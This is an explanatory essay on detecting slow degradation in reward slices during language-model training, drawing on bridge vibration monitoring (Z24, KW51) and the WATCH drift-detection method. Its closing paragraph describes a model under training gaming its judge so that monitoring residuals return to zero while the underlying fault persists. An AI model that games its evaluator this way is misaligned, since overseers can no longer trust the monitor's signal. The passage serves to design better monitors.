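Refitting the reference at every checkpoint best avoids false alarms from learning, but it is also the worst option for detecting slow drift. It suits a slice whose normal learning curve is unknown, as long as the main concern is a sudden failure such as the broken tool schemas in Tam and colleagues' run. To detect a slow loss, the reference has to stay frozen long enough for the loss to exceed the noise. If the loss is 0.001 per step and the standard error is 0.04, the loss reaches two standard errors after about 80 steps.

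If a change in the training setup forces a refit, the engineer should save the old forecast and compare it with the new one at the same future step. Suppose the old curve predicted 0.70 at step 1,000 and the new one predicts 0.62. The slice's residual may return to zero after the refit even though the expected score has fallen by 0.08. Before accepting the new curve, the engineer should check whether the setup change explains the drop, for example by having a frozen judge or human raters score saved answers from before and after the change.

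## Removing a shared trend without removing the damage: bridge monitoring

A bridge's vibrations change with the weather, and engineers have to distinguish damage from those changes, much as someone monitoring a slice has to distinguish a decline on that slice from the effects of general learning. They can check their methods on the Z24, a Swiss highway bridge, because they know when its damage began. The Z24 was a concrete bridge built in 1963, with a main span of 30 meters. *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* reports that it had no known structural problems, but a new railway beside the highway required a bridge with a longer side span. Engineers put the Z24 through fifteen tests with progressively more damage before demolishing it at the end of 1998.

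Sensors had recorded the bridge's vibrations and the weather since November 1997. *A nonlinear cointegration approach with applications to structural health monitoring* (Shi, Worden and Cross, 2016) gives the dates of the first tests. On August 10, 1998, the engineers lowered one pier by 20 millimeters, and by August 18 they had lowered it by a total of 95.

Bridge monitoring usually measures natural frequencies, the rates at which a bridge tends to vibrate. Damage usually lowers these frequencies by making the bridge less stiff, but warm weather lowers them too. On the Z24 bridge, the asphalt stiffened below 0 °C and the frequencies rose sharply. Air temperatures ranged from −9 to 36 °C during the monitoring. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) reports that temperature affected the frequencies by about 30% and the damage affected them by about 7%.

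### Predicting a frequency from the temperature

Suppose a healthy bridge has a frequency of 4.00 Hz at 10 °C and loses 0.01 Hz with each degree of warming. Damage then lowers the frequency by 0.08 Hz. At 0 °C the damaged bridge vibrates at 4.02 Hz, faster than the healthy bridge at 10 °C. A fixed baseline misses the damage for the same reason that it misses the degraded slice in situation B.

The simplest remedy is to fit a regression that predicts the frequency from the measured temperature, using data from when the bridge is healthy. Peeters and De Roeck (2001) did this for the Z24 and proposed treating a frequency outside the model's confidence interval as a sign that something other than temperature had changed. In the example, the model predicts 4.10 Hz at 0 °C, so the residual is −0.08 Hz. The whole loss remains visible because damage to a bridge doesn't change the air temperature.

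The method depends on measuring every influence that matters. *On switching response surface models, with applications to the structural health monitoring of bridges* (Worden and Cross, 2018) describes a model of the Tamar Bridge in England that predicted a frequency from traffic alone and worked well except in strong winds across the deck. The bridge's vertical vibrations were unrelated to wind speed below 25 miles per hour but grew with it above that. Until the engineers discovered this, the wind's effect looked like an unexplained fault.

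### Cointegration: letting the frequencies cancel the weather

Cointegration does not require temperature measurements, at least in its basic form. It comes from economics, where researchers use it to study prices that drift together. A series is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its mean and variance, stay the same over time. Several drifting series are cointegrated if some weighted sum of them is stationary.

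For example, if a second frequency loses 0.02 Hz per degree, twice the first frequency minus the second doesn't change with temperature. If damage lowers only the first frequency by 0.08 Hz, this combination falls by 0.16 Hz. But if damage lowers the first by 0.08 Hz and the second by 0.16 Hz, the combination stays the same, because 8 degrees of warming would lower both frequencies by exactly those amounts.

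Shi, Worden and Cross (2018) tested cointegration on the Z24's first four frequencies in *A regime-switching cointegration approach for removing environmental and operational variations in structural health monitoring*. They estimated the weights from every other one of the first 3,000 readings, all taken before the damage. The standard method produced a largely stationary residual, but it also smoothed out the effect of the damage. The second frequency relates to the others differently in frost than in mild weather, so no single set of weights describes the healthy bridge accurately.

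They then allowed the weights to switch at one temperature, which the fitting procedure placed at 0.98 °C. The new residual shifted as soon as the damage began. It also had a few brief spikes before the damage, and it drifted upward for a while in the warm months, possibly because the training readings came from the cold season. Although this version was an improvement, the engineer now needs a thermometer to know which weights to use.

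In their 2016 study, Shi and colleagues instead predicted each frequency from the other three with a flexible curve, which they deliberately fitted to a period that included the long frost. The method detected the damage but also raised an alarm on day 225, which was 47 days before the first damage test. Heavy trucks standing on the bridge may have caused that alarm.

Such curves depend heavily on the training period. In *A topological analysis of cointegrated data*, Gowdridge, Cross and colleagues (2022) fitted one curve to the first 1,000 readings, which contained no large temperature change, and another to 1,000 readings that included a sharp drop. Only the first curve left visible temperature effects in the residual.

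### Frost and false alarms on a railway bridge

Studies of KW51, a steel railway bridge near Leuven, Belgium, counted the alarms. In *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM*, Wittenberg, Maes and colleagues (2026) fitted their models to data from May 2019 to March 2021 and monitored the bridge until September 2022. In May 2021, workers made a small, known change to the bridge when they replaced rails and temporarily stored the new ones beside the old.

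The researchers compared two charts that used the same temperature regression for the expected frequency. One assumed the scatter around the expected value was the same at all temperatures. The other allowed it to depend on temperature, since the frequency varied much more in the cold.

| Alarms | Constant scatter | Scatter depends on temperature |
|---|---|---|
| In the reference period | 17, of which 14 at or below 2 °C | 1 |
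| During the rail works | 0 | 1, on the last day |
| On the two days after the works | 0 | 2 |
| At other times in the monitoring period | 5 | 5 |

The second chart detected the works, though only at the end. It also removed nearly all the frost alarms from the reference period, but the researchers had fitted it to that period. In the later data, both charts raised five alarms unrelated to the works. Each had a target of about one false alarm in 500 days, and the monitoring period lasted about 550 days.

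The scatter of a slice's scores can also change as the model learns. If each of 200 answers passes or fails, the standard error of the average is 0.035 when half pass and 0.015 when 95% pass. An alarm line set at the start, two standard errors below expectation (−0.07), would be more than four standard errors below it when 95% pass. A line fixed early therefore becomes less likely to detect a small loss as the slice's pass rate rises.

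*Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2026) compares five ways of modeling this changing scatter. The KW51 test used an earlier and much larger change, the strengthening of the bridge in 2019. Most methods detected it without the usual clusters of cold-weather alarms. The most sensitive method raised its first alarm one to three days before the others, but it may also raise more false alarms.

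On a concrete bridge in Hamburg, where engineers had added sandbags weighing up to 2,160 kilograms, the more flexible model did worse. A model that simply added the effects of temperature and humidity raised 13 false alarms. One that also allowed the two to interact raised 65 and detected the sandbags 2 hours and 40 minutes later. Neumann and colleagues suspect that the monitoring period began with combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the training data, where a flexible model has little data to constrain it.

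### What disappears along with the trend

The same geometry applies to frequencies and to slices. Let x be the list of changes in all slices since the start, and let b list how much each slice normally gains from general learning. The product b · x multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Removing the trend then leaves

residual = x − [(b · x) / (b · b)] b

If x consists of some amount of normal learning, cb, plus a drift d, the learning disappears completely. So does the part of the drift that is parallel to b:

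residual = d − [(b · d) / (b · b)] b

For three equally weighted slices that normally learn at the same speed, b is (1, 1, 1). If the first slice falls by δ, the drift is (−δ, 0, 0), and the formula subtracts the average drift, −δ/3, from every slice. The residuals are −2δ/3 for the damaged slice and +δ/3 for each healthy one. These are the plain aggregate residuals, and the damaged slice's residual is smaller than its actual fall because the aggregate includes that slice. If all three slices fall by δ, every residual is zero.

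The result is less obvious when the model learns the slices at different speeds. In the last column of the table, the third slice normally gains a fifth as much as the others, so b is (1, 1, 0.2).

| Which slices fall by 0.12 | Residuals, equal learning speeds | Residuals, third slice learns slowly |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.080, +0.040, +0.040 | −0.061, +0.059, +0.012 |
| Third | +0.040, +0.040, −0.080 | +0.012, +0.012, −0.118 |
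| All three | 0, 0, 0 | +0.009, +0.009, −0.094 |

A fall in the slow slice stays almost fully visible, while a fall in a fast one loses half its size. The other fast slice, though healthy, then appears to have risen by nearly as much as the first appears to have fallen, so it is hard to tell from the residuals alone which of the two has changed. An equal fall in all three slices no longer disappears, but it looks like a failure of the slow slice alone. A drift of (−0.12, −0.12, −0.024) now disappears instead, a loss proportional to each slice's normal gains.

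More slices help only if most are healthy. If k of n equally fast slices fall by δ, the damaged ones have a residual of −(1 − k/n)δ and the healthy ones +(k/n)δ. When ten of twenty fall by 0.12, half the residuals are −0.06 and half are +0.06. The residuals would be the same if the other ten had risen by 0.12 instead.

Cointegration can hide more than this, because a single weighted sum reduces all the measurements to one number. In the formula that Shi and colleagues fitted for the Z24 above 0.98 °C, the first frequency has a weight of 23.0 and the third a weight of −1.0, so a given change in the third moves the residual only a twenty-third as far as the same change in the first. Similarly, the difference between two slices cancels a trend they share but contains no information about a third slice.

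The engineer also has to find b. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the measurements vary most, and the engineer can then remove the first few, treating them as weather effects. Neumann and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how many to remove. Removing too few leaves weather effects in the residual, and removing too many can also remove signs of damage. As with the slope β for a single slice, the engineer has to estimate b from data without the suspected drift.

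### WATCH: harmless changes in what a model receives

*WATCH*, a method from Prinster, Han and colleagues (May 2025), applies the idea of a measured covariate to monitoring deployed AI prediction models. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to predict the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If more young adults arrive, the data change but the model may still work well. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the model's predictions for children become wrong. WATCH should raise an alarm for the second change but not the first.

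The method starts from a set of calibration cases with known outcomes. For each new case, it computes a p-value, roughly the share of calibration cases on which the model's error was at least as large. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler bets against this, multiplying the wealth after each case by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. WATCH divides the money among such bets and, as in Li's monitor, raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold.

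WATCH weights the calibration cases to allow for a changed mix of cases. Suppose there are 50 easy and 50 hard calibration cases, and 2 of the easy ones and 18 of the hard ones have errors at least as large as the new one. The ordinary p-value is about 20/100, or 0.20. If only a quarter of recent cases are easy, each easy case gets a weight of 0.5 and each hard one a weight of 1.5. The p-value becomes (2 × 0.5 + 18 × 1.5)/100 = 0.28, so the new error counts as less surprising.

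In practice, WATCH has no labels for easy and hard, so it trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and derives the weights from the classifier's output. A second betting test, which uses only the inputs, determines when this adjustment begins. If the main test raises an alarm after the second test has detected a change, WATCH attributes the problem to inputs too unfamiliar for the weights to correct. If only the main test raises an alarm, the more likely cause is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

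WATCH treats a change in the mix of inputs as "harmless" if its weights describe the change correctly and the outcomes for each kind of input stay the same. The model's average error can still rise under such a change if more of the cases are hard.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on data from a survey of medical spending, changing the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of the true values. An unweighted betting test raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. On small photographs with altered brightness, the unweighted test responded even to the mildest alteration. WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe level, where just 30% of the photographs were unaltered. These results are averages of five runs.

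The adjustment did not slow detection when the relationship between inputs and outcomes really changed. On three datasets, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, about as many as the unweighted test. An older method that checks directly whether the prediction intervals miss too often needed 537 to 803. WATCH's advantage over the older method was much smaller when the researchers limited only the average time between false alarms. On bicycle rentals, the older method then took 154 cases and WATCH took 156.

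### Adjusting a slice for its prompts

An engineer can adjust a slice's reward for a changed prompt mix in a similar way. In the earlier example, a slice's average fell from 0.60 to 0.50 only because fewer of its prompts were easy. Weighting the old scores for easy and hard prompts by the new mix gives an expected average of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50, which matches the observed average and leaves a residual of zero. If the slice had scored 0.44, a shortfall of 0.06 would remain.

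This works if the model would still score 0.8 and 0.4, but training is meant to raise both scores. If healthy learning should have raised them to 0.85 and 0.55 by now, the expected average under the new mix is 0.625, and a slice at 0.50 is well below it. The weights correct for the change in prompt mix, but the engineer still needs a forecast for each kind of prompt. WATCH has the same limitation, and because it also responds to unusually small errors, a model that only got better could trigger an alarm.

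The adjustment can also hide damage if the model influences which prompts it receives. The ScaleRL recipe, for example, drops problems that the model has nearly mastered. In a long conversation, a poor answer can lead the user to ask a harder follow-up question. Adjusting for that difficulty as if it came from outside would hide a decline in scores that the model's own poor answer caused.

### Why learning has no thermometer

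Engineers can use temperature to correct a bridge's vibration data because they measure it separately and damage to the bridge doesn't affect it. A training run has no comparable independent measure of learning. The aggregate trend and a forecast from the slice's own history both infer progress from rewards that may have drifted, so degradation could alter the baseline used to detect it.

The engineer can measure some things independently of the rewards, such as the number of training steps or the compute used. But a training run passes step 400 only once, whereas a bridge returns to 5 °C many times while it is healthy. Steady damage to a bridge eventually stands out because the seasons reverse, but damage that grows steadily with the number of training steps looks the same as slow learning. Each new checkpoint also lies outside the range of steps used to fit the reference, so a training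 monitor always has to extrapolate, as the Z24 models did in their first hot summer.

Unlike a bridge, a language model can also change in response to the monitoring. Training already adapts the model to its judge. If the engineer gives more training weight to slices with negative residuals, training rewards any change that raises the judge's scores on those slices, so the residuals can return to zero even if the underlying fault remains.
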